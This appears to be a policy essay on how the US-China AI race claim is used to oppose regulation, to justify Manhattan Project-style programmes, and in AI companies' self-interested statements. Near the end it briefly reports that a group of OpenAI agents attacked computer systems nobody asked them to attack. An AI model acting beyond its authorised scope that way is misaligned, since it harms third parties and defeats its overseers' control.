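The oldest of these uses is to oppose regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, finds that industry representatives have cited an arms race for this purpose since the mid-2010s. Their targets included a federal data-protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. The group thinks the argument is now also used to seek subsidies and direct investment. A bill's failure is weak evidence that the race argument defeated it, because most bills in Congress fail anyway.

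A clearer test came in 2024, when California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to contact their representatives, warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings. The opponents got the result they wanted, but the race claim hadn't persuaded the legislature and wasn't the reason Newsom gave. He may have worried privately about competitiveness, which a veto message wouldn't necessarily show.

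In 2025 supporters of deregulation tried to block AI regulation in every state at once. On 22 May the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The leader of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements for it used the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and it never became law. The House vote doesn't show that the race claim persuaded members, since they were voting on a whole budget. The Senate vote is much more informative about the claim's influence because it was on the moratorium alone, and almost every senator who had heard the argument rejected the policy.

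The campaign for preemption, a national rule that overrides state laws, continued in other forms. Google had already asked the White House for preemption of state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI had warned that a "patchwork" of rules risked "undermining America's leadership position". In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the outcome depends on the courts or Congress.

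Preemption also has a justification that doesn't involve China, which is that a company may find one national rule cheaper to follow than fifty different ones. But this argument supports replacing state rules with a federal rule, and the 2025 moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them.

### The order that Trump postponed and then signed

In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because it was so good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. The White House responded by drafting an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) explains that most of the draft was about the government's own defences. The draft also proposed letting developers voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days before release, so that officials and selected partners could find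 and fix vulnerabilities. It explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May, but the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He thought the order "could have been a blocker", according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, slow American companies and give China the lead.

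Several other things could also explain why Trump postponed signing the order, although this evidence points to China. A source told Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that the main cause was that Trump "just hates regulation". The Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026) reports that he was speaking at an event about loosening a federal rule on refrigerants, which fits that explanation. Some of Nextgov's sources said that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. Someone in the technology industry also questioned why the Treasury should lead on software vulnerabilities.

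Accounts of the lobbying also conflict. Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had helped persuade the White House. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Musk denied this and that Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the decision. The industry was divided in any case. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system.

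The China argument against the order works only if the voluntary review later becomes compulsory or companies feel unable to refuse it, because the review doesn't slow down a company that declines to take part. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but accepted that voluntary programmes can become templates for mandatory ones, that 90 days is a significant delay in such a fast-moving field, and that the government might not have enough staff for the reviews. David Sacks also had an objection that didn't depend on China. He said that approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public.

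Twelve days later Trump signed the order after all. The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), allows the government up to 30 days of access instead of 90. It is otherwise nearly identical to the leaked draft, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR found only one other notable change, which added the Secretary of Commerce to the consultations (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that David Sacks had perhaps won a battle but "lost the war".

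At most, then, the race claim obtained a 12-day delay and a review period 60 days shorter. The shorter period may instead be due to technology companies, which had been pushing for a 14-day review. As of 22 May, the episode would have looked like a major victory for the claim.

The race claim isn't always a tool of AI companies. Trump used it again that September to oppose a slowdown that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he regarded leadership in AI as a contest with China, and that he and his allies dismissed the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. By early October he had also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, while announcing a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026).

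### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri calls the reasoning behind many of these requests the "Regulation Sacrifice." It is the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and that winning will make it secure. In its full form, the belief is that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any near-term reduction in risk from oversight, so the country should win first and regulate later. Abiri asks whether deregulation would deliver the security its supporters promise. He doesn't argue about whether "arms race" is the right description.

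Abiri identifies three assumptions that would all have to be true: the lead lasts, rules slow developers down enough to matter, and the security gained by arriving first outweighs the dangers of releasing powerful AI quickly with little oversight. He rejects all three, relying for the first mainly on the evidence that AI leads disappear within months.

On whether rules slow developers down, Abiri first notes that China has substantial AI regulation. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for generative AI services, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot Ernie Bot for about six months while regulators completed one. This matters because rules can change the gap between the two countries only where those rules differ. But Abiri also reports that Chinese regulators dropped a plan for blanket licensing from the 2023 rules, apparently to support the industry, which he sees as a narrower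 version of the same sacrifice.

Most of his other evidence comes from outside AI. The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a series of reforms. A British "sandbox", in which financial companies try out products under supervision, cut the time to authorisation by 40 per cent. IBM reported that adopting standards for tracking the origin of data cut its time to clear data from outside suppliers by 58 per cent.

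These examples show that good design can make regulation faster, but they are weaker evidence that regulation causes little delay overall. The drug figures compare slow review with faster review, not with no review. Companies that join a sandbox may be better prepared than those that don't. IBM was describing its own data management, not compliance with a regulator. Abiri himself offers a counterexample in the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. He says it raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and affected small banks most. He concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do. The evidence supports this conclusion better than his stronger claim that the trade-off between safety and innovation is "largely illusory".

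On security, he argues that rivals soon acquire the same capabilities, while the dangers of weak oversight remain. He expects more cyberattacks and misinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that nobody controls. He concedes that the sacrifice "might prove rational" if a year's lead let a country secure its critical infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence. The disagreement is therefore partly about how a government would use the extra time, which supporters of deregulation seldom specify.

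The term is useful for recognising an argument, but it describes an extreme position that few speakers adopt in full. Cruz objected to European-style regulation, which does not rule out accepting another kind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in 2025 that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". People can also oppose a particular rule because they think it would do little for safety, without believing that speed is worth any risk. Abiri's many quotations show that companies and politicians use the race to argue against regulation. They are weaker evidence for his claim that the Regulation Sacrifice has become "a dominant policy paradigm", and the ten-year moratorium, which he presents as its high point, failed.

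## Testing the Manhattan Project comparison

The historian Alex Wellerstein used a Google alert to track calls for a "new Manhattan Project" and found one almost every week. His examples, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, include projects for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. Many of the people making these calls probably meant only that the government should spend a lot of money. In AI policy, the phrase has referred to a government-run effort to build superintelligence, a contracting programme for AI companies, and a plan to use AI in scientific research. The history of the atomic bomb is relevant to all three, but it doesn't support them equally.

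### What the original was like

The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, gives a higher figure of about $30 billion in 2012 dollars to the end of 1945, because he adjusts for the cost of production-line labour. In today's money, the project cost somewhere between $30 billion and $45 billion. This was modest by wartime standards. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, an average of $5 billion for each of the four devices produced, while American spending on tanks came to $64 billion.

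At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of US economic output and 1 per cent of federal spending. The Congressional Research Service dates this peak to 1946, but monthly figures from the official history by Hewlett and Anderson show that spending was highest in 1944. The same share of today's economic output would be more than $120 billion a year.

The Manhattan Project's workforce reached 125,310 within 22 months of the project starting, according to a once-secret personnel report described in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Because people left constantly, Wellerstein estimates that about half a million, or one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945. Few of them were scientists. About 80 per cent of the money went on the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and only 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that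 designed the bomb.

The government owned the Manhattan Project's plants, and the Army supervised the contractors who built and ran them. The government was also the only customer, so the project didn't depend on market demand. Almost no one in Congress knew the project's purpose. Vannevar Bush, the scientist who oversaw the early work, told President Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The first money came from the president's discretionary funds, and officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions. The project cost five times Bush's estimate of $400 million, without public debate about the overrun. The secrecy didn't keep out Soviet spies, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

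The Manhattan Project had one goal, and its leaders could tell when they had reached it because the bomb they tested in New Mexico in July 1945 exploded.

Scientists on the Manhattan Project hurried because they feared a German bomb. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, notes that many of those who pressed for action were Jewish émigrés from Europe with good reason to dread a Nazi bomb. But according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, Germany had largely given up hope of a bomb before 1943 and never built an industrial programme to make one. In November 1944 the head of an American intelligence mission concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The work continued, and the target became Japan.

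This is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants a new Manhattan Project because of a rival. American officials believed they were in a race that Germany had largely abandoned, and they continued the project after they found out. Starting it may still have been the right decision given what they knew in 1942.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

The best-known case for a government AGI project is *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 if three trends continued: growth in compute, better algorithms, and "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use more of its abilities, such as giving it access to tools. AGI systems would then do AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year or less. The resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military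 advantage. He therefore wanted the United States to build it far enough ahead of China to be able to slow down for safety when necessary.

Aschenbrenner thought that no start-up could protect such a technology from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command it. He expected the US government to take charge in some form by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site, and he recommended that it do so. He didn't insist on nationalisation, and suggested that the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

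He thought the Manhattan Project was too small a financial precedent. He noted that spending on it and on the Apollo Moon programme each peaked at 0.4 per cent of the economy, whereas total AI investment could reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3 per cent.

Aschenbrenner used the Manhattan Project comparison more carefully than most, because he explained which features of the project he wanted to copy (mainly its security and chain of command) and why. His argument about China was weaker. He argued that China could steal American methods and build power stations faster than the United States, and he expected its leaders to come to recognize the importance of AGI. If he was right, China could become a dangerous competitor, but this doesn't show that it was already trying to build AGI.

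Aschenbrenner also founded an investment firm in 2024 to bet on the changes he predicted. By mid-2025 his fund, which shares its name with the essays, managed more than $1.5 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal. The fund is some evidence that he was sincere, since anyone who believed the essays might sensibly invest this way. It also means he gains when other investors adopt his view.

### The commission's recommendation

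Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar proposal, the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress set up the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, and all 12 members voted to approve the report.

The commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program". The programme would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", adding that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (Some early quotations have "usurp" instead of "surpass".)

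It also asked Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to provide the funding. It wanted the defence secretary to give a "DX rating" to goods the project needed, which could include Nvidia's chips, space in data centres and electrical transformers. Such a rating puts the government's orders ahead of other customers' but doesn't allow it to seize companies. The commission was therefore proposing to pay private developers and give them priority, which is quite different from running state-owned plants as in the 1940s.

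The report gives little evidence for the proposal. The commission's chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), describes the two countries as "neck-and-neck" across the emerging technologies it covers, which include batteries and quantum computing as well as AI. In AI, it found that China was making rapid advances but having "mixed success" in key aspects of the competition. The United States led in total compute and, together with its allies, had an advantage in advanced chips. These findings support the claim that the countries are competing in AI, but they don't show that China was racing to build AGI or that the American lead was in danger without a government programme.

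Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, wrote one of the most detailed critiques, *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, in Hyperdimensional. He thought the recommendation read "like an insertion" because he couldn't find the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" anywhere else in the nearly 800-page report. He suspected that some commissioners were testing the public's reaction.

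Ball also listed practical questions that the commission hadn't addressed. Would the government merge the leading AI companies, and if so, who would choose between their technical approaches? Could the many foreign citizens who work for them take part? Would the public be allowed to use the result? He thought the United States might not win a race run by governments, because China can build power supplies and data centres very quickly and could gather its chips in one place.

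His doubt that AI developers would need data centres costing $100 billion now looks dated, because companies have since spent on that scale. But his objection that the commission never justified its main proposal doesn't depend on how much data centres cost.

Other critics found technical mistakes. The report refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These errors do little to weaken the case for an AGI programme, but they suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the text. The report's definition of AGI is a more serious problem. A system that only equalled people at every task would meet the first half of the definition but not the second, so Congress would have no clear way to tell whether the programme had succeeded.

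Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software, defended the proposal to Reuters. He said that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. That is a reasonable reading of history, and it supports the claim that the prize is large. He also said that "China is racing towards AGI", the claim that most needed evidence. Sam Altman had reportedly told American officials of a Chinese AGI project as early as 2017. The lack of evidence in the report doesn't prove that China had no such project, but a commission with classified briefings and 59 expert witnesses was better placed than most to make the case.

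In fairness to the commission, recommendations to Congress are usually short. Congress would have had to work out the details before spending anything, and it could have asked Ball's questions in hearings.

By March 2026, researchers at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission were pointing to a different kind of competition. *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but argues that China can gain an advantage by using AI throughout its factories and collecting the resulting data. Open models reduce the compute this requires, so even successful controls on training compute might not prevent it. A crash programme to build AGI would not directly help American factories use the AI that already exists.

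### "Manhattan Project 2" and the Genesis Mission

Gibbons reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, while visiting Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the original project enriched uranium. The comparison comes naturally to an energy secretary, because his department grew out of the Manhattan Project (House Science Committee, *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, 2026). But Wright was describing a race run mostly by private companies, so the phrase didn't refer to any particular programme or budget.

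Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with an executive order that compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Its stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The Energy Department is building a shared platform of scientific data, AI models, supercomputers and automated laboratories, and it began with a list of 26 challenges, such as fusion power, predicting water supplies and keeping nuclear materials secure. Genesis is meant to use AI in research rather than to build AGI, so it is not what the commission proposed.

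The early sums were small. According to the Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the department awarded $320 million for the platform, then invited bids for another $294 million of work on the challenges. Most of this came from existing budgets, although Trump's 2025 tax and spending law had added $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons.

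The programme then expanded in July 2026, when the government announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies and the Department of Energy selected 278 projects. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) doesn't say how much of this money is new or over how many years the agencies will spend it. Part of the contribution is datasets and research facilities that agencies already have. The Department of Energy (2026) reported that companies and other partners promised a further $800 million, which included computing credits, expertise and access to AI models as well as cash.

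The administration's 2027 budget request makes the scale of its commitment harder to judge. It includes $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum technology, which would support Genesis and pay for supercomputers. But the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows a nearly offsetting cut of $1.1 billion to the Office of Science, which funds much of the research that Genesis is supposed to speed up. As of mid-2026, the House had indicated that it wouldn't fund the new office, and the Senate was still deliberating.

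The Institute for Progress supports Genesis but objects to the historical comparison, because "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26". It wants the department to choose a few goals with measurable results, such as a specific cut in the cost of nuclear power. The July announcement instead lists 18 challenges across the government, ranging from childhood cancer and road maintenance to parts for nuclear weapons. With so many goals, no single test like the one in New Mexico will be able to show that Genesis has worked. This doesn't make it a bad programme, since ordinary research agencies also pursue many goals at once.

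### The proposals beside the original

| | Manhattan Project | Aschenbrenner's project | Commission's programme | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.2 billion ($30–45 billion today) | Part of AI investment of up to $1 trillion a year | No figure | Over $5 billion in federal commitments |
| Peak share of the economy | 0.4% | About 3%, including private money | No figure | About 0.02% if spent in one year |
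| Workforce | 125,310 at peak | A few hundred core researchers, plus builders | No figure | 278 project teams chosen in July 2026 |
| Secrecy | Extended to almost all of Congress | Core research at a secure site | Not discussed | Mostly public |
| Ownership | Government, using contractors | Government control, possibly through companies | Private companies with federal contracts | Federal laboratories with private partners |
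| Product | An atomic bomb | Superintelligence | AGI, with an unclear definition | Many scientific results |
| Feared rival | Germany, which had no comparable programme | China | China | None specific to the programme |

Only Aschenbrenner's proposal resembles the Manhattan Project in secrecy and state control. The commission's proposal is also framed as a race to a single prize, while Genesis shares the project's connection to the national laboratories but little else.

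Politicians have used the comparison loosely before. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with decades of federal energy research, because people were citing both as models for energy policy. It looked at funding, the perceived threat, the clarity of the goal and who would use the technology. Energy research differed most in its goals and its users. It had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its products had to succeed in the market, whereas the government was the customer for both the bomb and the Moon landing.

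On these criteria, Genesis is much closer to energy research than to the bomb. An AGI programme would have a more unified goal, but its important customers would still include private businesses and consumers, who care about price and reliability. Ball made a related point by comparing AGI to electricity and computers. Every modern army depends on both, yet few people would think a Manhattan Project was the right way to develop either.

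### Public and private money

The commission and Aschenbrenner both wanted the state to mobilise resources, but companies are already doing so. The Institute for Progress puts industry investment in new AI data centres at over $100 billion. That estimate is low, since the largest technology companies' capital spending now runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Even so, the estimate is about 20 times the federal commitments to Genesis and close to what the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy would equal today.

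In 1942 no company would have built an atomic bomb on its own, so the bomb required public money. That argument doesn't work for frontier AI in 2026. Advocates of a large public programme have to identify work that private investors won't fund. The Institute for Progress suggests basic science, classified research and national coordination problems such as the electricity grid. One could add AI safety research, to the extent that competition discourages companies from doing enough of it. These are good reasons for public spending, but they support a programme that complements the companies' work instead of racing to the same goal.

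Private finance also affects whether anyone could stop AI development. Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that profit and financial engineering drive it but did not drive the Manhattan Project. He repeats a colleague's observation that winding down that project would not have caused a stock market crash. Roosevelt could have ended it with an order, disappointing only the few people who knew its purpose, whereas a president who halted frontier AI would face investors, employees and anyone with a pension invested in technology shares. Tooze's argument suggests that the comparison makes AI development seem more controllable than it is, although it doesn't establish how much damage a halt would do. The argument also supports Aschenbrenner's view that the state should take charge, since a government-owned project would be easier to cancel.

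Tooze also complains that people choose historical analogies with consoling endings, talking about the Manhattan Project and much less about Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### Secrecy and sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contains the most direct objection to a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Two of its three authors are unlikely critics. Eric Schmidt chaired the national commission that in 2021 urged much higher AI spending to compete with China, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which sold services to the Pentagon, when the paper came out. The third, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety.

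Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the plan assumes rivals would do nothing while the United States acquired the means to dominate them. A rival would probably notice, because the project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and a workforce that foreign spies could infiltrate. If the rival believed superintelligence would bring lasting domination, it would have a strong reason to interfere. It might begin with covert attacks on the software or the training process, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally threaten to bomb the data centres. They call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They would rather the United States deter others from bidding for superintelligence, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and compete by other means, such as making more chips at home. Corin Katzke and Gideon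 Futerman also argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a race would defeat its own purpose.

The history of the bomb supports part of this objection. In February 1943, British-trained Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at a plant making heavy water for German nuclear research. Germany never carried out a similar attack on the American project's plants in Tennessee. Wellerstein says Axis intelligence-gathering inside the United States largely failed from the start, and thinks this explains the Axis powers' ignorance of the project better than American secrecy does. A modern rival may be better informed.

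The sabotage argument has gaps too. A rival would have to know when a project was close enough to success to justify an attack, and an AI developer can spread its training over several sites. Attacking an American data centre might also start a war, which is a good reason for restraint. And a frightened rival would have the same motive to stop a private company that was about to build superintelligence as it would to stop a government project.

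Advocates of a Manhattan Project for AI who describe China as determined to win can't easily assume that it would let the United States win. If China didn't believe that superintelligence was coming, it would have no reason to sabotage an American project, but it would also have little reason to race towards AGI.

Gibbons raises a different objection, though she finds the nuclear comparison useful as a warning about giving individuals too much power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies can release models that might eventually contribute to the deaths of many people. But a missile does its damage directly, while the harm from a released model depends on what users later do with it. Nuclear history offers little guidance on that, because governments have never sold warheads to the public. Gibbons concludes that the US government needs more time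 to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a crash programme would probably leave it with less. A government project also wouldn't necessarily solve the problem of concentrated power, since it could move decisions from a few executives to one president.

### What the comparison gets right

The Manhattan Project shows how fast a government can move. In less than four years it turned laboratory physics into an industry and produced working bombs. It could also pursue several uncertain methods at once. It built three kinds of uranium enrichment plant, a plutonium works, and heavy-water plants in case graphite failed in the reactors. A company answerable to shareholders might have had to choose one method. If the United States ever needed to build secure data centres and power supplies very quickly, this construction effort would be a relevant precedent, more so than the better-known work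 of the physicists at Los Alamos.

The Manhattan Project is a single case, however, and advocates picked it because it succeeded. They don't call for a new Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which the US government set up after the oil crises of the 1970s. The corporation was supposed to support large energy projects, but it closed in 1986.

Aschenbrenner's strongest use of the comparison is about security. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German physicists had a flawed measurement of their own and turned to heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, but it illustrates how one withheld result might slow a rival. Frontier AI developers today hold many such results, and experts rate their security well below what would stop a determined state.

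The Manhattan Project had military guards, censorship and isolated sites, and Soviet spies still got in, so a government takeover of AI companies might not keep their secrets safe either. This history suggests that AI companies need much better security, and that a lead which depends entirely on secrets may not last. Governments can require or pay for better security without taking over the companies.

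Officials didn't form a committee on the bomb's long-term consequences until May 1945, two months before the first test. Wellerstein blames haste and secrecy for the fact that the United States had no coherent policy on atomic energy when the war ended, and for the mistaken belief that the American monopoly would last. Anyone who thinks AGI will matter as much as the bomb should therefore want the government to start working early on how to control it, whether or not there is a crash programme to build it. Wellerstein would accept a new Manhattan Project only in response to a threat as grave as a Nazi bomb seemed to be. Supporters of an AGI project believe they face such a threat, so they need to show that it is real this time.

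The comparison may reveal most about the people who build dangerous technology. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the scientists' reasons for continuing and found them eerily similar to those of AI developers today. He infers that superintelligence is extremely likely to be built if it is feasible. The similarity is worth taking seriously, but a history of people who built the bomb will naturally contain many reasons for building it. Germany also had able physicists and was at war, but in 1942 it decided against an industrial bomb programme because success seemed unlikely.

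## What AI developers have said, and what they stood to gain

AI companies' statements about China are worth hearing because the companies know more about the technology than almost anyone else in the debate. But the statements are hard to take on trust, because the companies also gain or lose from what governments do about AI.

### How to weigh an interest

A company's stake in a claim is a reason to check the claim, but not to reject it. Suppose a reader thinks a claim about China is as likely to be true as false, then hears it from a company that would profit if people believed it. The reader guesses that the company would make the claim nine times out of ten if it were true, and eight times out of ten if it were false. Hearing it should raise the reader's confidence only slightly, from 50 per cent to 53 per cent, so the reader still has to look at whatever evidence the company offers.

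A company's claim is stronger evidence if making it would lose the company a lot of business. The company might make such a claim 30 per cent of the time if it were true, and 3 per cent of the time if it were false. A reader who was 50 per cent confident in the claim beforehand should then be about 91 per cent confident.

What a company gives up also needs checking. A company that tells a newspaper it would welcome regulation gives up little compared with one that turns away paying customers. Calls for caution can serve a company's interests, just as calls for speed can, because a burden that falls on every company can help the one that bears it most easily. A large developer may be able to afford safety tests that would ruin a small one, and if all developers slow down together, the leader keeps its lead.

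Having a stake in AI doesn't show that someone is insincere, either. People who believe that AI will decide the balance of power are unusually likely to found or join AI companies, so they may have held that belief before they had a stake.

### OpenAI

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to say that AI needed a Manhattan Project, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, an interview with the *New Yorker* reporters Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Marantz says that the enemy in Altman's comparison was China when the subject was national security and Google when it was business.

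In April 2026 Farrow and Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses how Altman sold OpenAI's products to regulators and world leaders as well as to investors. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the part of the investigation that matters most for the race claim. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When they asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He made similar claims at several meetings and promised proof, but never supplied it. The officials investigated and found no sign of such a project. One of them later said the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

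This is a clear case of a race claim made alongside a request, with no evidence to support it. But the account depends on officials recalling private meetings nine years later, and the one who called it a sales pitch was inferring a motive. China did publish a national AI plan in 2017, so Altman may have heard an exaggerated account of something real. OpenAI was also a nonprofit at the time, so the money would have gone to an organisation he helped run, not to shareholders. Kanchwala gives no reply from Altman to this part of the story. Farrow, who says the reporters spoke to Altman more than a dozen times, reports a more general answer in which Altman talked about being a people pleaser, admitted that this had caused problems, and said that he had changed.

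Another episode is harder to reconcile with the warning. Some people at OpenAI told the reporters that its leaders had considered selling AGI to the highest international bidder, with China, Russia and the United States competing for it. OpenAI says this was just one of many ideas, and nothing came of it. But a company that expected a Chinese lead in AGI to be a disaster would have had little reason to discuss selling China the technology.

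Altman's later public statements are better documented. In 2023 he told the Senate that the United States should create a federal agency to license and audit powerful AI models. When he returned in May 2025, the hearing was mainly about winning the AI race, according to Fortune (2025). In his written testimony, he said that the future of AGI could be "almost unimaginably bright", but only if the country took steps to ensure an "American-led version of AI". At the same hearing, he asked for regulation "that does not slow us down".

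OpenAI stood to gain a good deal from those steps. The day before the hearing, it had announced OpenAI for Countries, which extends its $500 billion Stargate data-centre project abroad. Altman had unveiled Stargate beside Trump the day after the inauguration, as The Information recounts. American-led AI meant, among other things, that foreign governments would buy from OpenAI and the American government would help it to build. Altman's testimony would have served OpenAI equally well if China had been far behind, though that doesn't show he was wrong about who should lead.

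Sam Altman has been less enthusiastic about restricting chip exports than OpenAI's rival Anthropic. *OpenAI's Sam Altman 'Worried' About China's AI Progress* (Malik, 2026) quotes him as saying "I'm worried about China" and reports his view that chip restrictions alone are unlikely to hold it back. That view may be correct, but it also fits OpenAI's interests, since someone who doubts that China can be slowed down will put more weight on building faster at home.

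OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also put money behind the race claim. In August 2025 he and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. According to Transformer, the fund supports candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

By September 2026 Altman's tone had changed again. At a meeting of G20 ministers he described OpenAI as "the pragmatic centrists", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He said close work with government safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved, and confirmed that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's new model, Astra. In another interview that week, Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026),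 he said OpenAI did not want to be "the only company" because that would be bad for global stability.

These statements are welcome, but they were easy to make. The review was voluntary, so OpenAI could decline the next one, and no company expects to be the only one reviewed. OpenAI also had reasons to look responsible. It planned to sell shares to the public in 2026, and over the summer a group of its AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident.

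### Anthropic

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic because they were alarmed by how fast OpenAI was moving. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since become the industry's most prominent advocate of staying ahead of China.

Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is mostly about the good that AI could do, but it also contains a geopolitical plan. He called it an "entente strategy" and credited the idea to a draft from the think tank RAND. A group of democracies would develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals, then use incentives and threats to influence other countries. As Transformer describes it, authoritarian governments could either convert to liberal democracy in return for AI's economic benefits or face a superior military equipped with AI. Amodei expected the prize from the race to AGI to be large enough to change how other countries are governed.

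He soon tied his argument to a specific request, for export controls. In January 2025 Amodei and Matt Pottinger, who had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that the incoming Trump administration could establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world" (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). Later that month, after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei published an essay defending export controls. He wrote that if China could get millions of chips, "we'll live in a bipolar world", and that even at parity with the U.S., China could probably direct more talent, capital and attention to military uses (quoted in ArnoldIT, *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle*, 2025).

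Amodei told ChinaTalk that he wrote it because he had seen people new to the subject conclude that DeepSeek had found a uniquely cheap way to build AI, when the cost of building models had been falling steadily for some time. The explanation is plausible, and an AI developer was well placed to correct the mistake. The correction also suited Anthropic. If a cheap Chinese model really had been as good as it first seemed, investors would have had less reason to finance an expensive American one.

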